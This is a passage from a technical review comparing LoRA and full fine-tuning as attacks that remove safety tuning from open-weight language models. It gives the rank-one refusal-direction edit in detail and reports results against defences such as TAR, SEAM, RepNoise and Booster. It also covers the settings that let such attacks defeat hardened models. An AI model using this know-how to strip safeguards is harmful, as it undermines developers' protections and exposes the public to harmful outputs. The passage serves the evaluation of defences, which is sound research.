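of the arithmetic. Eight times as many passes would therefore take about 5.6 times as much computation. Even the saving per step may not show up as time saved, since Biderman and colleagues found that standard LoRA software tended to run more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch size. LoRA's saving in memory is more dependable.

### Batch size and placement of the adapters

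With large batches, LoRA can fall behind full fine-tuning. When Thinking Machines trained on 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap in loss grew with the batch size, and raising the rank didn't help. They suspect that the product of two matrices LoRA trains is harder to optimize than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, though, so an attacker has little reason to use large ones. The attacks in TamperBench all used a batch size of 16, and no one seems to have directly tested how batch size changes the gap in safety removal.

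The choice of matrices matters more in ordinary training. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters on the MLP matrices alone, even with about the same number of trained parameters (0.25 billion for attention at rank 256 and 0.24 billion for MLP at rank 128). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not improve results further. Biderman and colleagues also found that attention-only adapters did worse on code.

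Removing refusals seems to be less demanding. Hsu and colleagues matched full fine-tuning on Llama 2 with adapters on only two attention matrices per layer. The 70-step attack on gpt-oss-20b trained an adapter on just one layer. Covering more of the model could still make an attack more effective, but neither result suggests that full coverage is necessary.

### Expected effects on the gap

In the table below, a positive gap means full fine-tuning does more damage than LoRA. The expected effects are based on the direct measurements, the mechanisms and the results from ordinary training.

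| Factor | Expected effect on the gap | Direct evidence from safety removal |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Large and positive if LoRA uses a low rate that suits full fine-tuning; small if each method has a suitable rate | Moderate: one fivefold change in LoRA's rate had a very large effect, and comparisons at other rates fit the pattern |
| Rank | Small for a few thousand examples or fewer; positive if the attack has to teach a large body of knowledge | Weak: one comparison of two ranks, at a learning rate too low for LoRA |
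| Amount of data | Small up to thousands of examples; positive for very large datasets | Weak: one test on one model, with LoRA only |
| Share of harmful data | Unclear | Weak: tests with LoRA only, and conflicting results for harmless data |
| Training length | Positive in short runs unless LoRA's learning rate is raised | Weak: one comparison, with a low learning rate for LoRA |
| Batch size | Positive for large batches | None that isolates the effect on the gap |
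| Matrices with adapters | Positive for attention-only adapters on hard tasks; small for removing refusals | Weak: one tie with attention-only adapters on Llama 2 |

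## Why a low-rank change can be enough

Adapters often remove refusals about as well as full fine-tuning, although they train far fewer parameters. Research on chat models suggests this is because much of a model's tendency to refuse depends on a single direction in its activations. A rank-one change is enough to remove that direction from a weight matrix.

### The refusal direction

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B. Each layer reads the list and adds to its values, and the final version determines the next token. A "direction" is a pattern across these numbers that can be present in varying degrees.

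Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between the average residual stream activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They did this at different layers and token positions, which gave many candidate directions, and kept the one that worked best on separate instructions.

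Erasing this direction from the residual stream made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answer many of them. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusals. An edited Llama-3-8B model could still repeat a refusal sentence when asked, so erasing the direction doesn't work just by blocking certain words.

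The direction seems to exist before safety tuning. In the four pairs of models that Arditi and colleagues checked, the pretrained version already showed the direction strongly on harmful instructions and weakly on harmless ones, even though pretrained models don't refuse. Safety tuning may therefore connect an existing signal to refusal, which would be a smaller change than creating the signal.

### Removing a direction is a rank-one change

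Let u be the refusal direction, written as a column of numbers and scaled to length 1. For a residual stream x, the number uᵀx measures how much of u is present, and erasing the direction gives

x − u(uᵀx).

An attacker can build the same operation into the weights. Take a matrix W that turns an input t into Wt and adds the result to the residual stream. Removing the part of Wt that lies along u gives

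Wt − u(uᵀWt) = (W − uuᵀW)t.

The new matrix is W′ = W − uuᵀW, and the change is

W′ − W = −u(uᵀW).

Here u is a column and uᵀW is a row. Their product has rank one, so a rank-1 LoRA adapter can express this change exactly, with B = −u, A = uᵀW and a scaling factor of 1.

A rank-one change can alter every weight in a matrix. Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let u = (0.6, 0.8). Then uᵀW = (1.2, 3.0), and the change −u(uᵀW) has the rows (−0.72, −1.80) and (−0.96, −2.40). All four weights change, but the change has rank one because its second row is 4/3 times its first.

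Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the edit with the direction on the other side of W and add a factor c for its strength:

W′ = W(I − c uuᵀ), so W′ − W = −c(Wu)uᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. This is again one column times one row, with B = −cWu and A = uᵀ.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a rank-one adapter has 8,192 parameters, or 0.05% as many as the matrix itself. Arditi and colleagues edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the one that converts tokens into their initial lists of numbers. Most LoRA attacks don't change that matrix, so they can't reproduce the edit exactly. An exact match may be unnecessary, because Kuo and colleagues removed many refusals by editing only two matrices in a single layer at a time.

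### How well the edit works

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arditi and colleagues compared a rank-16 LoRA attack with erasing the direction. They trained the adapter on 243 harmful requests with compliant answers, which took about 10 minutes on one GPU. In the table below, an increase in loss means the attack has disturbed the model.

| Attack | Share of requests refused | Share of answers judged safe | Loss on general text | Loss on the original model's answers |
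|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.97 | 2.348 | 0.195 |
| Direction erased | 0.01 | 0.15 | 2.362 | 0.213 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.382 | 0.273 |

The two attacks removed refusals almost equally well. LoRA produced somewhat more unsafe answers but moved the model further from its original behaviour. Arditi and colleagues didn't run full fine-tuning, but it could have reduced the share of answers judged safe by at most another 0.08.

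The edit usually did little damage to general ability. Every edited model did worse on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, but scores on the other tests fell by less than 1% on average. Some scores fell further, such as Qwen 7B's on GSM8K, which dropped from 48.1% to 41.8%.

Kuo and colleagues tried the edit on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the ordinary model and two they had trained with SEAM and TAR, which are defences against fine-tuning attacks. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on three public test sets. The second-to-last column uses a single version of the edit, chosen on separate requests. The last column counts a request as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it.

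| Test | Model | No attack | One edit, chosen in advance | Any of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary | 13 | – | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 58 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 6 | 26 |
| AdvBench | Ordinary | 5 | – | 97 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 84 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 30 | 62 or 68 |
| HarmBench | Ordinary | 7 | – | 97 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 8 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 40 | 33 or 77 |

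(The paper gives two different results for TAR on AdvBench and HarmBench. On HarmBench, 77% looks more plausible, since 96 edits together shouldn't do worse than one of them.)

The last column overstates what one attacked model can do. To reach those figures, an attacker would have to keep up to 96 modified models and pick out the successful answer to each request. The results for a single edit are more realistic. On BeaverTails, a single edit raised success from 2% to 58% for SEAM, but only from 5% to 6% for TAR.

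So a rank-one change can undo most refusals in an ordinary chat model and in at least one model trained to resist fine-tuning. The weaker results on TAR suggest that the effect depends on how the developer trained the model.

### More than one direction

Some refusals remain after a single direction is removed. In experiments by Arditi and colleagues, the edited Llama-2 7B model complied with 79.9% of HarmBench requests when given no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but with 22.6% when given its default system prompt, which tells it to be safe. Qwen 7B showed no such difference. The edited Llama model had therefore kept some ability to refuse, though this hardly limits the danger because an attacker can leave out the system prompt.

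*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, although the safety-related directions were relatively similar. Parts of the refusal behaviour remained after ablation. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two further complications. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse. A jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

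These findings weaken the claim that refusal depends on one direction, but they do much less to the case for adapters. Suppose an attacker has to remove m directions instead of one. If U is a matrix whose m columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 covering the same space, the edit becomes

W′ = W − UUᵀW,

and the change has a rank of at most m. Removing a separate direction for all 11 kinds of refusal would therefore take a rank of at most 11, which is within the capacity of an ordinary rank-16 adapter. This argument does assume that the remaining refusals also depend on directions that can be removed in this way, and Wollschläger and colleagues stress that nonlinear effects matter too.

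*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) started from the weights and found a larger but still limited region. The researchers recorded the output of each matrix in Llama 2-Chat during refusals and during ordinary answers, then removed the part of each matrix that mattered for refusing but not for ordinary answers. These safety-critical parts made up about 3% of the individual weights or, in a separate analysis, about 2.5% of the ranks. Removing them raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90% and reduced general ability only slightly.

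Wei and colleagues point out that a LoRA adapter can carry out the rank-based removal. But in a matrix with 4,096 rows, 2.5% is about 100 ranks, more than the 8 to 64 that Hossain and colleagues allowed in TamperBench. An attacker probably doesn't need that many, because Arditi and colleagues also removed most refusals from Llama-2 7B with rank-one edits when they left out the system prompt.

### Adding refusals with low rank

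If refusing is a simple behaviour, a small adapter should be able to both install and remove it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested this in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, using reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters that were good at mathematics but had weak safeguards. They trained the models on harmful requests paired with refusals, using either full fine-tuning or rank-1 LoRA on the MLP matrices.

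The rank-1 adapter made the 14B model about as safe as full fine-tuning did. On the 7B model, the share of safe answers was about 0.03 lower than with full fine-tuning. The adapters also preserved most of the models' reasoning ability, which full fine-tuning reduced. Both methods used the same learning rate, so the reduction may be partly due to a rate that was too high for full fine-tuning.

If a developer trains a model to refuse by adding a matrix BA to a weight matrix, subtracting BA restores the original weights, and −BA has the same rank as BA. A rank-1 adapter is therefore enough for an attack to exactly undo any safety tuning done with a rank-1 adapter.

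Full fine-tuning leaves a more complicated change. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and its stable rank is the sum of their squared sizes divided by the square of the largest size. The stable rank is close to 1 if one piece is much larger than the rest, and it is 50 if there are 50 pieces of equal size. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that full fine-tuning on refusals changed most layers of the 14B model by a matrix with a stable rank of about 40 to 100. A small adapter couldn't reverse such a change exactly, but an attacker doesn't need to restore the weights from before safety training. The rank-1 result suggests that much of the extra change isn't needed for refusing.

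Turner and colleagues (2025) used rank-one adapters to induce broad misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour well beyond the subject of the training data. A rank-one change can therefore affect a wide range of behaviour, not only refusals.

### What training finds

All this shows that an adapter can express a change that removes refusals, but not that training will find one. Training only makes the compliant answers in the data more probable, without directly targeting the refusal direction. If the learning rate is too low, training can end far from any change that removes refusals, as probably happened in the weaker of the two rank-32 attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

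Even direct edits work well only if the search finds a good one. When Kuo and colleagues picked one of their 96 edits at random, it succeeded on only 4–5% of requests to the SEAM model, while the edit they had chosen in advance succeeded on 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman may have seen another search problem when they varied the rank on the 14B model. Safety fell noticeably as the rank rose from 4 to 64, then recovered with full fine-tuning. An adapter of rank 64 can express everything that one of rank 4 can, so the drop can't come from a lack of capacity. The researchers suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimize. They also kept the learning rate and α the same at every rank, so these settings may have suited the higher ranks less well.

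A fine-tuning attack may succeed without removing the refusal direction. Wei and colleagues froze the weights they had identified as critical to safety, but this protected only against minor modifications. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safeguards. Kuo and colleagues found something similar when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to keep refusing after the direction edit. The training cut the edit's success rate on BeaverTails from 99% to 65%, but the success rate of a fine-tuning attack barely changed, from 76.6% to 76.8%.

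The rank-one algebra may not fully explain LoRA's success. It proves that one low-rank solution exists in many chat models, but LoRA may often reach a different one. The evidence that LoRA reaches a good solution therefore has to come from attacks that people have run, such as the rank-16 attack of Arditi and colleagues and the TamperBench search.

### Similar behaviour, different weights

Hu and colleagues designed LoRA on the hypothesis that the weight changes needed to adapt a model have low rank. If so, LoRA might reach roughly the same weights as full fine-tuning while training fewer parameters. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* presents evidence that it does not. The researchers split weight matrices from before and after training into rank-one pieces and checked whether the largest pieces of each trained matrix resembled any piece of the original.

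After full fine-tuning, the largest components of a weight matrix nearly always resembled components of the original matrix, because training had only slightly adjusted the existing structure. LoRA instead added large components unlike any in the original, called "intruder dimensions". In LLaMA2-7B models trained on code or mathematics, these appeared at ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none, and its effect on the weights looked much like that of full fine-tuning.

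Intruder dimensions also affect behaviour. When the researchers shrank them after training, the model recovered much of its lost ability to predict ordinary text and did almost as well on the new task as before. So two models can score the same on the task they were trained for and still differ in which earlier abilities they have lost.

None of these models had been attacked to remove their refusals. The number of intruder dimensions grew with the size of the dataset before levelling off, so an attack with a few hundred examples might add relatively few of them. The findings are a reason to test attacked models for lost abilities, but they don't show which method removes more safety tuning.

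*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* examines what happens when someone tampers with part of the training data. The main experiments used BERT-large, an older model that classifies text. One type of attack flipped the labels of 5–35% of the training examples at random. The other planted a backdoor by adding a short string of symbols to fewer than 0.5% of the examples and giving all of those the same label.

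The random labels reduced LoRA's accuracy more than full fine-tuning's, but LoRA resisted the backdoor better, by up to 30% on some tasks. The proposed explanation is that LoRA's training steps use only r directions of the input, which leaves the model less room to learn a separate response to a hidden trigger. The same restriction makes it harder to fit the clean examples while also learning the mislabeled ones.

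The theory treats the network as infinitely wide, and it wrongly predicted that the spread of A's initial random values would affect vulnerability to random labels. In practice, the spread made almost no difference. The setting also differs from a fine-tuning attack, where the attacker chooses all of the data and doesn't need to hide a trigger among clean examples. The study still shows that a low-rank restriction can make some behaviours harder to learn and others easier to disrupt, so equal results on refusals from low-rank and full fine-tuning are no reason to expect equal results from every kind of training.

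### Suppressed behaviour and missing knowledge

The same algebra suggests where full fine-tuning should have an advantage. Suppose an attacker wants to change a matrix's output by y₁ when the input is x₁, by y₂ when it is x₂, and so on. The adapter's change ΔW must then satisfy

ΔW xᵢ = yᵢ for every i.

Every output of a rank-r matrix is a combination of the same r directions. So if the required changes y₁, y₂, … span m independent directions, the adapter needs a rank of at least m.

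Every change needed to remove the refusal direction is a multiple of u, so m is 1 however many harmful requests there are. By contrast, each fact the model has never learned may need its own change, so m can grow with the number of facts. If 1,000 facts all required independent changes, a rank-16 adapter on one matrix couldn't store them all exactly.

A real model can work with a lower rank than this calculation implies, because the change can be spread across hundreds of matrices, facts in the same field overlap, and a useful answer doesn't require exact outputs. So we can't use the calculation to find the rank at which an adapter would start to fail, but it is consistent with LoRA's weaker results on raw text in the experiments of Biderman and colleagues.

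The gap between parameter-efficient and full fine-tuning should therefore be small when safety tuning has only suppressed something the model can already do, provided that the attacker finds a suitable learning rate and trains for long enough. The gap should be larger when the attacker has to teach the model a large amount of knowledge it lacks. After unlearning, the gap could be small or large, depending on whether unlearning hid the knowledge or erased it.

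## Models hardened against fine-tuning

LoRA and full fine-tuning remove ordinary safety tuning about equally well once each has suitable settings. They could differ on hardened models, which developers train to keep their safeguards through later fine-tuning. Developers often do this by training the model against a simplified version of an attack. If that version uses full fine-tuning, the protection may not extend to LoRA, and vice versa.

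### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a defence called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In their main experiments, they tried to keep attackers from recovering hazardous knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

They began by scrambling the model's internal activity on hazardous text, pushing the residual stream at each token towards a fixed random vector. For biology, they then repeated the following cycle 750 times:

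1. Attack the current model with 64 steps of full fine-tuning, mostly on hazardous text.
2. At several points during the attack, measure how confidently the attacked model predicts a separate batch of hazardous text.
3. Work out which change to the weights would make those predictions less confident.
4. Measure how well the model from before the attack still handles harmless text.
5. Go back to the weights from before the attack and adjust them to improve on both measures.

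If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the training minimises

λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ).

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resisting attacks and preserving ability. L_retain is the model's ordinary prediction loss on harmless text plus a penalty for how far its activations on that text have moved from their original values.

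Step 3 uses a shortcut because tracing the effect of every weight through 64 training steps would take too much computation. Tamirisa and colleagues write the attacked weights as θ + Δ, where Δ is the change made by the attack, and treat Δ as fixed. They compute the gradient at θ + Δ and apply it to θ.

For hazardous knowledge, L_TR is the negative entropy of the attacked model's predictions. Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is ln(128,256) ≈ 11.76. A model close to that maximum picks tokens almost at random and can't produce a useful answer.

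Maximising entropy eventually blocked the whole simulated attack. The researchers also tried the more obvious choice of maximising the attacker's own training loss, but the loss rose sharply only in the first few steps of the simulated attack and stayed low later on.

### How a defence can stop one method and miss the other

Every simulated attack in TAR's training was full fine-tuning. For hazardous knowledge, the attacks used a learning rate of 0.00002 or 0.00004. The training therefore directly protects the model only at the weights these attacks reached. A LoRA attack starts from the same weights but moves them in other directions, because its updates have low rank. TAR's protection might carry over to those directions, but its training objective doesn't guarantee this.

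*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), a survey and test of defences, describes a different approach called SEAM. It trains the model so that the gradients for harmful answers and ordinary tasks point in opposing directions. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful answers should then damage its general ability. SEAM also trains the model to refuse and directly raises the loss on harmful answers.

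A toy model with two weights shows how the choice of training method could affect such a trap. Suppose the gradient of the harmful loss is (1, 0) and the gradient of the ordinary loss is (−0.8, 0.6). The table shows the first-order change in each loss after one training step with a learning rate of 0.1. The restricted attackers can move the weights only along the given direction.

| Attacker | Change in weights | Harmful loss | Ordinary loss |
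|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | (−0.1, 0) | −0.100 | +0.080 |
| Restricted to (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.036, −0.048) | −0.036 | 0 |
| Restricted to (0.6, −0.8) | (−0.036, +0.048) | −0.036 | +0.058 |

Full fine-tuning triggers the trap. The attacker restricted to (0.6, 0.8) learns more slowly but avoids all the damage, while the one restricted to (0.6, −0.8) suffers more damage for each bit of progress than full fine-tuning does. A restriction can therefore help or hurt the attacker. A real adapter works in many directions across hundreds of matrices, which would probably even out much of this luck, so the example shows only that the two methods can give different results. In a real case, Kuo and colleagues used rank-one edits, which are a restricted change, to undo many of a SEAM model's refusals.

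Conversely, a defence built to resist LoRA attacks might not stop full fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues describe one such defence, AntiDote, which trains a model against simulated LoRA attacks.

### Twenty-six attacks on TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology version of TAR with 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each. The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing would give 25% on either test. The MMLU column leaves out subjects related to biosecurity. RMU is the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP.

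| Model | MMLU, before attacks | WMDP biosecurity, before attacks | WMDP biosecurity, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Scrambling only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The attacks restored most of what RMU and scrambling had hidden. With TAR, the model regained on average

(35.2 − 25) / (70.5 − 25) ≈ 22%

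of the undefended model's advantage over guessing. The simulated attacks therefore made a large difference, although the model paid for it with 12.6 points on MMLU. Giving resistance less weight in the formula (λ₁ = 1 instead of 4) kept MMLU at 62.5% but let the average after attacks rise to 39.9%.

Only two of the 26 attacks used LoRA. They trained rank-16 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.00004. Most of the full fine-tuning attacks used the same rates, but LoRA usually does best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning, so these were probably weak LoRA attacks. Even so, Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's robustness varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning and against some learning rates outside the range used in its training. They take this as a sign that the defence is sensitive to the choice of simulated attacks.

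The average of 35.2% says little about LoRA. If both LoRA attacks had brought the model all the way back to 70.5%, the other 24 would still have averaged

(26 × 35.2 − 2 × 70.5) / 24 ≈ 32.3%.

The chemistry results look even better for TAR, with an average of 27.1% over 24 attacks, compared with 47.8% for the undefended model. But two of those attacks also used LoRA, and if both had fully restored the undefended model's score, the other 22 would have averaged 25.2%, almost exactly chance. These worst-case calculations show that a defence could fail completely against LoRA and still have an excellent average, but they don't estimate how well the LoRA attacks actually worked.

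The researchers expect that future work could easily fix the weakness, because they had already fixed a similar one. An earlier version of TAR had failed against a different attack, which combined a phase of training on harmless text with a phase on hazardous text. This attack raised the biosecurity score to 58.7% before the researchers added it to the simulated attacks, and to only 29.7% afterwards. The average score over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. It is reasonable to guess that the same remedy would work for adapters, but the researchers didn't test this by adding LoRA to the simulated attacks. The remedy would also protect only against the kinds of attack that the developer thought to include.

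The evidence for refusals is weaker. Here L_TR rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. After five attacks, the average success rate on HarmBench was 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any attack, the rate was higher for TAR, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%. TAR also lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3. All five attacks used full fine-tuning, so they don't show how well TAR's refusals withstand fine-tuning with an adapter.

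### Results that depended on small details

RepNoise is a defence that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise, so that an attacker's training has less information to use. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Representation Noising* and also published attacks that defeat it. When the attacker trained on 10,000 harmful examples for one pass, the defence held at lower learning rates but failed at 0.0003 and above. Rates above 0.0008 ruined the model's writing, so the attack was usable only between 0.0003 and 0.0008.

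The result also depended on the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. At a learning rate of 0.00008, RepNoise withstood three passes with one seed but failed after a single pass with another. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and didn't average over seeds in their main results.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how misleading results from a single seed can be. It compares RepNoise with a newer defence, BECON, on a harmfulness score where lower is safer.

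| Attack | Defence | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| 20 passes | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

On the first seed, RepNoise looks much the better defence under both attacks. On the other two, it does worse than BECON every time.

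Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) had already examined both RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Zloczower and colleagues, repeating the attacks with other random seeds overturned conclusions from the original tests, as did changing the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or data. Qi, Wei and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on such defences in their current state.

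They also found that TAR's resistance to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning varied with the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced their earlier, steadier results to a software fault. A data-loading tool had ignored the random seeds they set, so the test attacks used data orders already used in the model's defensive training. With the fault corrected, TAR resisted fine-tuning consistently for 500 steps, but the results diverged after that.

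They also found that their supposedly harmless training data contained a lot of hazardous material, which had left the model open to attack through prompts alone. They cleaned the data, retrained the models and no longer saw that weakness. The 26-attack results above come from the corrected version and are averaged over three seeds.

Reordering the data changes the simulated attack much less than switching to LoRA does. If reordering can determine whether a defence holds for 1,000 steps, a developer has little reason to assume that resistance to full fine-tuning will carry over to adapters.

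### Hardened models in TamperBench

These defences have done worse in more recent tests. Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to search for strong attack settings against five published hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and TAR was the most resistant. After malicious attacks, it refused 38% of requests on average, while the undefended model refused 10%. Its highest StrongREJECT score under any attack was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. A second automatic judge rated TAR more favourably, giving it an average of 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

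But the hardened model had lost much of its ability before anyone attacked it. It scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, where the undefended model scored about 45% and guessing gives about 10%. Part of the drop came from answers that ignored the requested format, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 24%.

This low starting point also makes the 10% utility limit less reliable. For this model, the limit allows a drop of only 1.8 points, barely more than the standard error of

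√(0.18 × 0.82 / 560) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points.

Whether the search kept or discarded a run could therefore depend on chance, and TAR may look stronger than it is because some of the most harmful runs happened to fall below the cutoff.

Hossain and colleagues also built their own hardened models by applying seven defences to each of three models with 8 billion parameters. Using the settings from the original papers, they found the following:

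- Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.
- TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

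These averages mix full fine-tuning, LoRA and other attacks, so they don't show which method a given defence resists better.

Some defences may have failed because their designers had a weaker attacker in mind. To test this, the researchers limited the LoRA attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful. At TamperBench's usual batch size of 16, that is at most about 20 harmful examples. They then searched for the settings of Booster and TAR-V, another implementation of TAR, that defended best against this attack.

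The tuned defences helped against the weak attack. Booster cut the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for the pretrained Llama-3-8B. TAR-V cut the score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82, tuned or not, so testing only the weak attack on Qwen3-8B would have made Booster look successful.

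### Why defences wear off

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences and argue that they share one weakness. Each is designed around a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack, and nothing enforces the protection after release. An attacker can keep training until the weights have moved beyond the range that the defence protects.

A rough calculation for TAR shows how quickly that could happen. With the Adam optimizer, each step of full fine-tuning moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. At a learning rate of 0.00002, the 64-step attacks simulated in TAR's defensive training can move a weight by about 0.0013, while a 500-step attack can move it by about 0.01, almost eight times as far. TAR often withstood 500 steps, so its protection extends beyond the simulated attacks, but there is no guarantee of how far.

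To test the argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attacked each with rank-16 LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples. They ran the attack for three passes through the data (3,375 steps) at each of three learning rates (0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001), and measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run.

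All 72 attacks on defended models made the models more harmful. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, and individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the defences made almost no difference at the highest learning rate. The six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

The damage to general ability varied a lot, as these attacks at the highest learning rate show:

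| Defence and model | Harmfulness, start | Harmfulness, end | Ability, start | Ability, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to make harmful training destroy a model's general ability, but the CTRAP model lost only about 13% of its starting score. That would still exceed a 10% limit on utility loss on this measure.

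VAA did better. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness at the highest learning rate peaked at 0.363 and fell back to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker ended up with a poor model. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout. However, that model's ability score was 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. As with TAR, the defence that resisted best had already made the model much less useful.

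The study ran each attack with a single seed and didn't include TAR, SEAM or RepNoise. It also used only LoRA, so it doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have overcome the defences sooner. It does show that an attacker often doesn't need full fine-tuning to defeat a hardened model.

### Is full fine-tuning a safe upper bound?

Full fine-tuning can in principle reach any weights that LoRA can, because merging an adapter into a model just produces another set of weights. The most harmful model within reach of full fine-tuning is therefore at least as harmful as any that LoRA can produce. A tester might infer from this that a model that survives full fine-tuning must survive LoRA as well.

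The conclusion doesn't follow, because a test measures only what the training finds, which may be less than it could find. On an ordinary model, both methods tend to get past the refusals. The developer of a hardened model has chosen starting weights from which a certain kind of training fails. If the developer simulated only full fine-tuning attacks, as in TAR, the model has been trained most directly to resist a full fine-tuning test.

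So full fine-tuning doesn't reliably show how much of a hardened model's safety training an attacker could undo. This conclusion rests mostly on how the defences work and on TAR's uneven results against adapters. It would be stronger if a direct comparison, with well-chosen learning rates for both methods, found that LoRA succeeded where full fine-tuning failed. LoRA isn't a reliable test of the worst case either, particularly for a defence such as AntiDote that trains against adapters.

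A tester should use both full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, tune the learning rate separately for each, repeat the attacks with several seeds, and continue well past the length of any simulated attack. The worst result matters more than the average, since an attacker needs only one method that works. It also makes sense to compare the attacked model's ability with the undefended original's, because a defence that ruins the model before release can otherwise look strong.

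It makes sense to start with LoRA because it needs much less memory than full fine-tuning. If a LoRA attack succeeds, the tester has shown that the defence fails and can skip full fine-tuning. If the attack fails, full fine-tuning is still worth running despite the extra memory.

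## Models from which the knowledge was removed or withheld

After unlearning or data filtering, an attacker has to recover or teach the knowledge as well as stop the model from refusing. By the rank argument, LoRA should still match full fine-tuning if unlearning has only hidden the knowledge, but it should do worse if the attack has to teach many new facts.

### Unlearned knowledge comes back quickly

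In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training, added a published TAR model, and attacked all 65 models.

For each method, the table covers the version that best combined a low score on the biology part of WMDP with preserved general ability. The second column shows how the researchers trained the model to unlearn. The fourth gives the highest score after any of six kinds of attack on the model's weights or internal activity, including full fine-tuning and LoRA. Guessing gives a score of 25%.

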